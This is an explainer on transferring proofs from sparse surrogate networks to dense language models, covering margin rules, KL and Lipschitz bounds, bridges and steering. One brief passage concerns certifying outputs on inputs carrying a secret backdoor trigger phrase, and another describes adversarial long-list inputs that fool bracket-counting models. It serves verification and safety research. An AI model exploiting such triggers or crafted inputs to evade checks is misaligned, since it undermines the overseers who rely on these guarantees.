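# Transferring guarantees from sparse interpretable surrogate models to deployed dense models

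## What a surrogate model is and what a guarantee about it says

A sparse surrogate is a neural network with few nonzero weights, or few active features, that researchers train to stand in for another network. The other network is usually dense, meaning that almost all of its weights are nonzero, as in nearly every language model in commercial use. Dense networks use computing power efficiently, but they are hard to interpret and even harder to prove anything about. Both tasks are usually easier with sparse networks, though these are less efficient. A researcher can therefore show that the sparse network has some desirable property and hope that the dense one has it too.

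The main question is then whether the dense model has the property if the surrogate has it and the two models are close.

### Dense, sparse and modular networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers each layer produces are called activations, and they change with the input.

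A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at others, and copies "values" from the positions that match. An MLP transforms each position separately. These components communicate through the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this stream as a shared channel. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any layer equals the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components.

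Each neuron in a dense network connects to thousands of others, but in a weight-sparse network most of those connections are missing because most weights are exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, the resulting network has many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

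An activation-sparse model may have all its weights, but only a few of its units are active on any one input. Sparse autoencoders use this kind of sparsity. They are auxiliary networks that rewrite a dense model's activations as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large set, and many of these features correspond to concepts a person can name. A model can have both sparse weights and sparse activations. Gao and colleagues also limited activations to about 1 in 4 nonzero at the points where components read and write.

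Modular models are mostly not sparse in their weights. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, replaces the usual single MLP with several smaller ones (the experts), and a router picks a few of them for each input. Only part of the network runs at a time, but almost every weight in every expert is nonzero. Gao and colleagues therefore class such models as weight-dense, and the difficulties of dense models apply to them too.

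### A model that closes quotation marks

Closing a quotation is a task small enough to follow from start to finish. A Python string has to close with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The model receives the code up to the end of the string and has to give the matching mark a higher probability than the other one.

To find out how a sparse model does this, Gao and colleagues looked for its circuit, the small subset of units and connections that carries out the task. They ablated units, which here means freezing their activations at their average values, and searched for the smallest set that could still do the task. The circuit for the quote task had 12 units and 9 connections. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer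 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type forward, which raises the probability of the matching mark. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuits, performance on the corresponding tasks collapsed.

Dense models rarely yield anything this compact. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same overall prediction error and found that circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over their tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They deleted one weight at a time, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its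 rule also held on new text. About 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights met this test in two weight-sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still lack a short description.

Sparsity also makes networks easier to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) found that exact verification was almost intractable even for small digit-recognition networks until training drove many of their weights to zero, which left the solver with fewer variables to handle.

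The sparse model is used for analysis and the dense one for deployment because sparse models currently need too much computing power to deploy. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of comparable ability.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee has a property, a domain and a strength. The property is a condition on the model's output, and the domain is the set of inputs over which someone claims that it holds. For a network $f$, a domain $D$ and a property $\psi$, the claim in its strictest form is

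$$\forall x \in D:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

The strength is what stands behind the claim, which may be a proof or something less.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) states all of this explicitly for the quote task. The property is that the closing mark that matches the opening mark gets a higher score than the other closing mark. It compares only these two marks, so a model could satisfy it while giving its highest score to an unrelated token. In Somani's largest experiment, the domain is a list of 1,280 prompts, half with single quotes and half with double. The claim does not cover inputs outside the list, and Somani reports that a solver found a violation on one such input of at most three tokens.

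Formal verification means proving such claims. Testing cannot prove them, because a test checks one input and not the whole admissible set (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). A verifier searches for a counterexample. It can do this by writing the network's arithmetic, the limits of the domain and the negation of the property as a system of constraints and giving the system to a solver. Any solution is an input in the domain that violates the property, so if the constraints have no solution, the property is proved.

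Bound propagation usually takes less computation. It starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each activation, ending with the output. These ranges tend to be too wide. In a two-input example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, both inputs lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The second input cancels, so the true output is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. Simple interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation because it treats the sum and the difference as independent quantities, each between −2 and 2, so it gives an output range of −4 to 4. Suppose the property to verify is that the output stays below 3. That property is true, but these ranges cannot confirm it, so the verifier returns "unknown". Such a method is sound, meaning that it never certifies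 a false property, but incomplete.

A complete verifier splits the domain into pieces and computes a tighter range on each, which can take a very long time. Verifying networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is NP-complete in general, so no known method settles every case in polynomial time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Most are image classifiers and controllers, and the sentence classifier among them has about 4,000 parameters. These verification tools can't handle large language models, which is a large part of the reason for wanting a surrogate.

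### Proofs, statistical bounds and test results

A worst-case proof covers every input in the domain. Somani's simplest one concerns a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, for which the quote task has exactly 128 possible inputs. A solver showed that a three-connection circuit from this model picks the matching quote mark on all of them. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit 128 times would have shown the same thing. But the solver also showed that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each of the final residual-stream activations, which no finite number of runs could show. The proof over 1,280 prompts is of the same kind. It concerns a model the size of GPT-2 small (OpenAI's 2019 language model), which Somani had altered beforehand to make the proof feasible. Both proofs describe the circuit in exact arithmetic, but the software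 that runs it rounds its numbers, so the proven circuit differs slightly from the running program even when no surrogate is involved.

Somani also extracted a 17-connection quote circuit from a model of the larger size and tested it on 512 fresh prompts. It chose correctly on 511, but this result doesn't guarantee that it will choose correctly on other prompts. Even a perfect score can mislead. In another of Somani's experiments, a short program agreed with a sparse model's quote circuit on every example in the data used to select the program, but a solver found a three-symbol input on which the two disagreed. Gao and colleagues also relied on tests to evaluate their circuits. Their usual standard was an average task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent on the correct token, and a circuit can meet that average while failing on individual examples.

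A statistical bound lies between the two. It is a limit that holds with a stated probability for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. If Somani's 512 prompts had been independent random draws from some distribution of Python code, the single failure would have shown with 95 percent confidence that the circuit errs on less than 1 percent of that distribution. The prompts came from a deterministic procedure, so this calculation does not apply. The verification tool NNV, one of the entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe, includes a statistical method based on conformal prediction. The method uses the errors on a random sample to set a limit that the error on a new draw will stay within, with a chosen probability. It handles large networks and inputs better than the tool's exact methods, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. A statistical bound also gives little assurance about rare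 inputs or inputs chosen by an adversary.

### How a surrogate is related to its original

The meaning of "close" depends on how the surrogate was made. In the loosest relation, the surrogate and the dense model are trained separately on the same data, as most of Gao and colleagues' sparse models were. There is some evidence that such models end up behaving alike. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models largely predict the same tokens badly, with a correlation comparable to that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. They also used their understanding of a sparse model's bracket-counting circuit to construct inputs that made the model fail, and similarly capable dense models failed on the same inputs. These similarities make a sparse model a good source of hypotheses about a dense one, but nothing in the training makes the two behave alike on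 any given prompt.

Distillation links a surrogate directly to the dense model by training the surrogate, called the student, to reproduce all the output probabilities of the dense model, called the teacher, rather than only its top answer. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) traces the technique to 2015 work by Hinton and colleagues, who wanted to compress large models into smaller ones. For the quote task, a distilled surrogate would learn the probability the dense model assigns to each mark, as well as which mark is more likely. However, this training does not constrain how the surrogate works internally, and two networks can produce the same outputs by different means, a difficulty that Barez and colleagues discuss as the proxy fidelity problem.

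Training the surrogate alongside the dense model and tying their activations together relates the two most closely. Gao and colleagues did this with bridges, learned pairs of maps that translate one model's activations at a given layer into the other's, and back. Training then penalises the sparse model for internal disagreement with the dense one as well as for wrong predictions. In the quote example, the aim is for the sparse model's signal for "double quote" to correspond, through the bridge, to a pattern of activations in the dense model that does the same job.

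Each step up in this order gives more reason to expect the two models to agree. But distillation and bridge training both reduce average disagreement over the training data, and the models can still disagree widely on a particular prompt when that average is low. A proof that the surrogate always closes its quotations correctly therefore does not yet show that the dense model does. Extending the proof to the dense model requires bounding how far apart the two models' outputs can be and comparing that bound with the margin by which the surrogate satisfies the property.

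## How a proof about one network can cover another

Call the dense model $f$ and the surrogate $g$. On each input $x$, each model scores every possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose a verifier has proved that $g$ chooses the right answer $y$ on every input in a domain $D$. Whether this proof also covers $f$ depends on the surrogate's lead and the approximation error $\varepsilon$. The lead is the smallest gap anywhere on $D$ between the surrogate's score for $y$ and its next-best score. The approximation error is the largest difference anywhere on $D$ between the two models' scores for the same answer.

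### The margin rule

At worst, the error lowers the score of the right answer by $\varepsilon$ and raises a rival's score by $\varepsilon$ at the same time. For any rival answer $j$,

$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) \ \ge\ (g_y(x) - \varepsilon) - (g_j(x) + \varepsilon) \ =\ g_y(x) - g_j(x) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If the surrogate's lead is more than $2\varepsilon$ throughout $D$, the right-hand side is positive and $f$ chooses $y$ throughout $D$. With a certified lead of 1.0 and an error of 0.3, the dense model's lead is at least 0.4. With an error of 0.5, the guaranteed lead falls to zero and the proof no longer covers $f$, although $f$ may well still choose $y$.

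*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this rule for networks simplified by pruning, or deleting some of the weights. The domain is the set of all small changes to one input. The paper also proves that if the pruned network's margin drops to $-2\varepsilon$ or below somewhere in the domain, the original network fails somewhere in the domain too. If the smallest margin is between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, the theorem doesn't determine whether the original network fails. The next step that takes the least compute is to run the original network on the input where the pruned network's margin was smallest, since a failure there would answer the question.

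The rule is often stricter than necessary. For the quote task, only the scores of the two quote marks matter, so errors on other tokens can be ignored. Bounding the error in the gap between those two scores is better still. If $f$ scored every token 5 higher than $g$ does, $\varepsilon$ would be 5, but every gap and every output probability would be the same in both models. The error in the gap is never more than $2\varepsilon$ and can be much less.

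Some forms of agreement make a margin unnecessary. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) distinguishes $\varepsilon$-equivalence, where outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$, from Top-1 equivalence, where two networks always make the same choice. If two networks are Top-1 equivalent, a proof about the top choice of one also holds for the other, however small the lead is. Top-1 equivalence would not be enough for the quote property, because both models could give their highest score to some third token and still rank the two marks differently. For a short list of inputs, one can check agreement on the two marks by running both models on every input. Somani proposes such a check to link a circuit that is hard to encode for a solver to a simpler stand-in.

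### Margins for other properties

The same reasoning gives conditions for other output properties. Each row of the table assumes that $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all of $D$.

| Property wanted of the dense model $f$ | What to prove about the surrogate $g$ |
|---|---|
| It chooses $y$ | Its score for $y$ leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ |
| An output stays below a limit $c$ | The same output stays below $c - \varepsilon$ |
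| The outputs never enter an unsafe set | The outputs stay more than $\varepsilon$ away from that set |
| It makes the same choice on two related inputs | It makes the same choice on both, with a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ on each |
| An output changes by at most $\kappa$ between two related inputs | The same output changes by at most $\kappa - 2\varepsilon$ |

Comparing an output with a fixed limit requires a margin of only one $\varepsilon$, because only the output can change. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses this fact to bound how often small random changes to a network's weights alter a safe-or-unsafe verdict. The verdict can change only if the output changes by at least the margin at some input.

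Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, applied the version for unsafe sets to ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They compressed 27 of these networks from six hidden layers of 50 neurons to two hidden layers of 10. They bounded the error for each pair and enlarged the unsafe set by that amount, which is equivalent to the condition in the table. In 18 cases, the compressed network's outputs stayed outside the enlarged set, which proved the original network safe. The error in those cases was at most 0.026.

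The other nine cases stayed undecided. Six of those originals were safe, but the errors ranged from 0.037 to 0.18, too large for the available margins. The other three were unsafe, so even a perfect surrogate could not have led to a proof. The method also helped least with the networks that were hardest to verify. Verifying all 27 originals directly took about 2,240 seconds, and the nine undecided ones took about 1,790 of those.

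Invariance properties compare two runs of the same model. In the quote task, for example, the closing mark should not depend on what is inside the string. Each run has its own error, so a bound on the change between runs loses $2\varepsilon$. This has an awkward consequence for sensitivity. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, meaning that it never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor of $K$. All that follows for the dense model is

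$$|f(x) - f(x')| \ \le\ K\,|x - x'| + 2\varepsilon.$$

For two inputs that are very close together, the $2\varepsilon$ term dominates. The dense model could equal the surrogate plus a fine, arbitrarily steep ripple of height $\varepsilon$. The surrogate's Lipschitz constant therefore does not transfer to the dense model, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

### Why a small average error is not enough

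These conditions all use the largest error on the domain, but training minimises an average. For language models the usual measure is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. If the dense model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the surrogate gives it $q_t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows without limit as the surrogate's probability approaches zero for a token that is likely under the dense model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

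On a single input, the KL divergence does give a margin rule. Pinsker's inequality, which *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proves in its analysis of students and teachers, limits the difference in the probability of any event to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The gap between two tokens' probabilities can shrink by at most twice that, or $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. If the divergence on an input is 0.02 nats, every choice the surrogate makes by a probability lead of more than 0.2 is therefore preserved. At 0.5 nats the lead would have to be more than 1, which is impossible, so the inequality no longer guarantees that any choice is preserved.

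Now suppose that 0.02 nats is the mean over a distribution of inputs. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity can reach a value $a$ on at most a fraction (mean$/a$) of the inputs, so up to 4 percent of inputs could have a divergence of 0.5 nats or more. The mean constrains rare inputs even less. An input with a probability of one in a million adds only a millionth of its divergence to the mean, so its divergence could be as high as 20,000 nats. Real models are unlikely to come near that figure, but a divergence of 20 nats is enough for the two models to make opposite choices with near certainty, and on that input it would add just 0.00002 nats to the mean.

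On a finite list of prompts, the mean divergence limits the largest divergence, but only loosely. With 1,280 equally weighted prompts, as in Somani's list, no single divergence can be more than 1,280 times the mean, so a mean of 0.02 nats still allows a divergence of 25.6 nats on one prompt.

There is also evidence that distilled models differ from their teachers in a systematic way. Earlier studies had measured the disagreement only on average, while *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) compared students and teachers input by input. In most settings, the students exaggerated their teachers' confidence. On image tasks, for instance, students were even less confident than their teachers on many inputs where the teachers had low confidence. Where a surrogate exaggerates upwards, its lead is larger than the dense model's, so a proof about the surrogate starts from an overestimate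 of the dense model's lead.

The training loss can also understate the average divergence, because some loss functions group tokens together before comparing the two models. As *Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out, grouping can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so a small loss doesn't show that the full divergence is small.

Guarantees about longer texts are harder still to transfer, because the divergences at successive tokens add up. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token passage generated by the dense model has a total divergence of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference between the two models' probabilities for an event only by 1, which is true of any two probabilities. Transferring a property such as "the answer never contains this string" therefore requires a much smaller divergence per token than transferring a property of the next token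 alone.

A proof needs the maximum gap between the two models. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) define this maximum for networks used in place of the equations of an electricity grid. Their "performance guarantee" is the largest gap between the equations and the network over all inputs the network may be given. Finding it is a hard optimisation problem. They cite an earlier team that could not solve a related problem for a 39-node test grid within five hours.

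### Adding up the error layer by layer

One way to make the problem smaller is to bound the error one layer at a time. Each layer then has a contract: if the activations going in differ between the two models by at most $e_i$, the activations coming out differ by at most $e_{i+1}$. The outgoing difference has two causes. The layer magnifies the incoming difference by at most its Lipschitz constant $L$, and the two models' versions of the layer differ by up to $\delta$ even on identical activations. Together these give

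$$e_{i+1} \ \le\ L\,e_i + \delta.$$

Li and colleagues prove this with a hybrid computation that runs the surrogate's layer on the dense model's activations. The hybrid's output differs from the dense layer's output by at most $\delta$, and from the surrogate's own output by at most $L e_i$. Only the surrogate's layers need a known Lipschitz constant, which helps because the surrogate is easier to analyse. But the bound $\delta$ has to hold for all the activations that the dense model can produce on $D$, including those that never came up in training.

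Both models start from the same input, so $e_0 = 0$. With twelve layers and $\delta = 0.01$, the final error is at most 0.12 if $L = 1$, so a lead of more than 0.24 is enough. If $L = 1.5$, the bound is about 2.6 and the required lead rises to more than 5. About a third of the 2.6 comes from the first layer, because the eleven later layers multiply its mismatch by about 86. The last layer contributes only 0.01. A surrogate built for proofs should therefore match the dense model most closely in its early layers.

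A value of 1 for $L$ is optimistic for a transformer. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the usual bound on $L$ is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the added part. If the two models have layers of different widths, $\delta$ also has to include the error of the bridge between them.

For a pruned network, Li and colleagues calculate $\delta$ by multiplying the size of the deleted weights (in a suitable matrix norm) by the largest activation that can enter the layer. Their experiments concern other parts of their method, so they do not show how large the resulting $\varepsilon$ is in practice. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) instead fixes a tolerance first and then merges neurons that match within it, an idea borrowed from the theory of dynamical systems.

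Contracts also save work when a model changes. After someone retrains one layer, only that layer needs a new $L$ and $\delta$, provided its output activations stay within the range that the later contracts cover.

### Why the Lipschitz constants are usually too large

The weak point of this method is $L$. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) notes that the theoretical bounds seem to be much larger than the true values. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the separate layers. That product equals the true constant only if every layer receives the kind of change it magnifies most, which is unlikely across many layers in a row.

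Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers of 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weight matrices. The version that matched an ordinary model's 39.4 percent accuracy at predicting the next token had a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$. With that bound, a mismatch near the input would have to be around $10^{-264}$ for the recurrence to give a useful guarantee. The largest activation in this model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so the model operated far from its worst case. Holding the bound below 10 reduced accuracy to 21 percent.

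Small networks lose less accuracy when their Lipschitz bounds are kept low. Newhouse and colleagues also trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that was as accurate as a conventionally trained one with a bound of about 7,600. Since the recurrence uses only the surrogate's constants, one might train the surrogate to have small ones and leave the dense model unchanged. But when the dense model's output changes by some amount between two inputs, an accurate surrogate's output has to change by nearly as much, so a surrogate can't be both much smoother than the dense model and close to it everywhere.

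Standard attention causes a further problem because it has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). In real transformers, normalisation layers keep those inputs within a fixed range, so a finite constant exists. Castin and colleagues showed that for a text of $n$ tokens this constant is at most proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to $n^{1/4}$. If a text becomes sixteen times longer, the bound quadruples but the measured value only roughly doubles.

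That measured value cannot simply replace $L$ in a proof, because Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs to the attention layers for which the constant grew like $\sqrt{n}$. These inputs were artificial activations that perhaps no text produces, but a proof using the measured value would have to show that no text in the domain produces them.

Local bounds are a partial remedy, limiting the magnification only within the region of activations that the two models can reach on $D$, which is all the recurrence needs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), for example, derives a local bound for attention from the way a head spreads its attention over the positions in the text. In the twelve-layer example, lowering $L$ from 1.5 to 1.1 reduces the final error from about 2.6 to 0.21, and the required lead from more than 5 to about 0.43. However, local bounds take more careful analysis,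 as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks in its chapter on certified defences. Using one requires a proof that both models' activations stay inside the region, which grows with the domain. Methods that track the difference between the two networks directly can give tighter results than the recurrence.

### Properties of the outputs and claims about the inside

So far, we have considered only properties that depend on a model's outputs. Researchers often want to know about the inside of a model too, and closeness of outputs helps much less with that. Somani verified four properties of the quote circuit, covering both kinds. Two of them are that the circuit makes the same choices as a reference program and that irrelevant changes to the input do not affect its choice. Both are conditions on the outputs, so the margin rule can carry them over to a dense model.

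Another of the four is that every connection in the circuit is necessary, meaning that deleting it changes the choice on at least one input. This does not carry over to the dense model, even if the two models' outputs are identical. Suppose a single connection in the surrogate carries a signal to the output, positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. The dense model could send half of that signal along each of two parallel connections and produce the same scores on every input. Deleting the surrogate's connection would leave it unable to distinguish the two marks. If either of the dense model's connections were deleted, the other would still carry a signal of the right sign, so the model would make all the same choices.

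The remaining property is robustness to changes in the final residual-stream activations. For the circuit in the larger model, Somani proved that changing each of these activations by less than 0.01515 doesn't alter the choice on any of the 1,280 prompts. Output agreement doesn't guarantee the same tolerance in another model either. A second model with final activations half as large and read-out weights twice as large would produce the same scores but have only half the tolerance. The certificate does cover any model that has the same read-out weights and whose final activations each differ from the circuit's by less than 0.01515, so such a model makes the same choices on those prompts. A dense model of a different width would need a bridge before its activations could be compared with the circuit's.

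Claims that a mechanism is absent are even harder, because a mechanism in the dense model may be idle on the whole domain or duplicate another one, and neither case can be detected from the outputs. Somani encountered this problem after replacing attention heads in a small model with short programs and retraining it. In one run the KL divergence fell to 0.0000074, yet the model could still do the task without using the installed program. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads matter, the mechanism moved to another head further downstream.

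To transfer claims like these, the two models have to agree under interventions too. Let $a$ be an intervention on the surrogate, such as deleting a connection, and let $a'$ be the matching intervention on the dense model. The requirement is that for every input in $D$ and every intervention in a stated set,

$$|f_{a'}(x) - g_a(x)| \ \le\ \varepsilon \quad \text{for every score.}$$

The margin rule then applies to each combination of input and intervention. Suppose the surrogate prefers the double quote when intact and the single quote once a connection is removed, each by more than $2\varepsilon$. The dense model's choice then also flips under the matching intervention $a'$, if the intact models are also within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This shows that whatever $a'$ removes is necessary in the dense model, though it may be a pattern spread over thousands of neurons. Gao and colleagues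 move towards such agreement by training on hybrid runs, in which a bridge passes activations from one model to the other partway through, but their training losses are averages too.

Even agreement under interventions does not prove that the dense model lacks a given component, because every matched intervention starts from something in the surrogate and so never targets a component that has no counterpart there. Sometimes a claim about outputs can replace the claim of absence. For example, one can try to prove that the dense model never gives a harmful output on a domain that includes inputs with a secret trigger phrase, rather than that no component responds to the phrase. The margin rule can transfer such a guarantee from the surrogate, but only with a bound on $\varepsilon$ for inputs containing the trigger, and the surrogate's training data may have included none.

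## Learned bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Bounding the error layer by layer and matching an intervention on one model with an intervention on the other both require comparing the two models' activations. These cannot be compared directly, because the two residual streams may have different widths, and even at equal widths the tenth number in one stream has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other. Gao and colleagues therefore train bridges together with the sparse model to translate activations between the two models.

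### Training the sparse model

The sparse model is a transformer much like GPT-2. In most of the experiments it has eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. It learns to predict Python code in the usual way, except that training sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step. The share of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of the run, from all of them to as few as 1 in 1,000. For the largest and sparsest models, spreading the reduction over 80 percent of the run worked better. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so they can become nonzero again later.

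The learning rate has to rise as the number of nonzero weights falls. Without that adjustment, reducing the number gradually brought no benefit. Each neuron also keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to stop activating permanently. One part of the model stays dense. It is a table that scores each possible next token given only the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens commonly follow which.

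A function called AbsTopK limits the number of nonzero activations by keeping the $k$ values largest in magnitude and setting the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues apply it throughout the attention and MLP blocks.

Sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and predictions, which is why the sparse models have so many neurons relative to their ability.

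### The bridges and their losses

The dense model is already trained and stays fixed. Each transformer layer has two sublayers, attention and MLP, and a bridge sits before each one, so a pair of four-layer models has eight bridges. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The encoder is a linear map followed by AbsTopK, and the decoder is a linear map.

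On a given text, let $h_i$ be the dense model's activations at the $i$-th bridge and $s_i$ the sparse model's. The first loss is the error of the translation in each direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(\mathrm{enc}_i(h_i),\, s_i\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(\mathrm{dec}_i(s_i),\, h_i\big)\Big].$$

Normalized mean squared error (NMSE) is the mean squared error divided by a measure of how large the target activations are. A low NMSE does not guarantee that a bridge preserves the model's behavior, because the part of an activation that decides the next token may be small. For example, if one direction among several hundred encodes the type of quotation mark, a bridge could lose that direction and still have a very low NMSE.

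The other two losses therefore look at the output. They use hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other. Write $f_{\ge i}$ for the part of the dense model from the $i$-th bridge to the output, and $g_{\ge i}$ for the same part of the sparse model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dense}\to\text{sparse}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g_{\ge i}(\mathrm{enc}_i(h_i))\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}\to\text{dense}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_{\ge i}(\mathrm{dec}_i(s_i))\big),$$

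where each divergence compares the next-token probabilities that the two runs give. If the first of these losses is low, the sparse layers can take over from the dense ones at any bridge and reach nearly the same prediction. If the second is low, the dense layers can continue from what the sparse layers have computed. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary loss for predicting the text.

These losses push the models to agree at each step as well as at the end. If one hybrid run switches from the dense model to the sparse one just before a given sublayer, and another switches just after it, the runs differ only in whether that sublayer is sparse or dense. If both runs end with the dense model's prediction, the two versions of the sublayer have nearly the same effect on the output, at least for that text.

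Ideally, training would cover every mixture of the two models. With $L$ sublayers, each either dense or sparse, there are $2^L$ mixtures. A four-layer pair has 8 sublayers and therefore 256 mixtures, while a pair with the 12 layers of GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers and almost 17 million mixtures. The losses cover only the mixtures that switch models once, which are 14 of the 256 and 46 of the 17 million.

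Gao and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation. It resembles estimating the effect of many small changes by adding up their separate effects, which works as long as the changes do not interact, but bridge errors can. During training, the decoder receives activations only from runs that began in the sparse model. In a run that goes from dense to sparse and back to dense, it receives activations that sparse layers computed from an imperfect translation of dense ones. Replacing one dense sublayer in the middle of the network with its sparse version creates a run of this kind, so training never directly tests the most local form of agreement.

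### Steering the dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested whether studying a sparse model can tell us anything about the dense model it is bridged to. They changed one channel in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. They ran two such experiments, both with four-layer models.

The first one used the quote task. After pruning the sparse model to its circuit for the task, they chose a residual-stream channel that carries the type of the opening mark to the last attention layer. They recorded its activation $a_t$ at each token $t$ of a prompt with a double quote, and its activation $a'_t$ when the quote was single. The change they made to the dense model at token $t$ was

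$$\Delta_t = \alpha\,(a'_t - a_t)\,w,$$

where $w$ is the bridge's row of weights for that channel, which has one entry for each dimension of the dense model. The steering strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). The row needs rescaling first, because the bridges translate the residual stream before normalisation, while the change applies to the normalised values that the next sublayer reads.

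As $\alpha$ increased, the dense model's probability of closing the double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. The change was made only to the input of the last attention layer, so the rise is fairly good evidence that the dense model also reads the type of the opening mark in that layer, and that the bridge found roughly the direction in which the dense model stores it.

The second experiment concerned the token that follows "True" in Python, which should be a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Gao and colleagues trained another sparse model with bridges to the same dense model and found a channel in it that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. They gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and steered it towards the channel's "while True" value at the input of the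 last MLP. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first experiment. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

Gao and colleagues plot both responses as curves on logarithmic axes without stating end values, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with anything. They also picked the two channels by hand, from circuits for two of their 20 tasks. A claim about a mechanism would transfer only if the dense model's output under the translated change stayed within a known distance of the sparse model's output under the original change. The experiments show that the dense model's output moved in the predicted direction, which is much weaker agreement.

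### An attack that worked without a bridge

In the bracket-counting task, a model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues' attack on this task used no bridge, and it also fooled dense models.

In the sparse model's circuit, one channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A later head predicts two closing brackets if this measure exceeds a threshold.

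The average is a poor measure of depth, because it also depends on length. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A flat list of 10 tokens then has an average of 0.1, while a nested list with two opening brackets and 40 tokens has an average of only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. So did the dense models, whose training had no connection to the sparse one. (A second attack put an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. It fooled the sparse model, but Gao and colleagues report the result on dense models only for long lists.)

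This suggests that the dense models also measure depth by something like an average, perhaps because that solution is easy for a transformer to learn, but other mechanisms could produce the same failure on long lists. The result also shows how much easier it is to transfer a weakness than a guarantee. Someone who suspects a weakness after studying a surrogate can test for it by running the dense model on the suspect input, but no single run can confirm that the dense model never fails.

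### Applying the margin rule to a bridged pair

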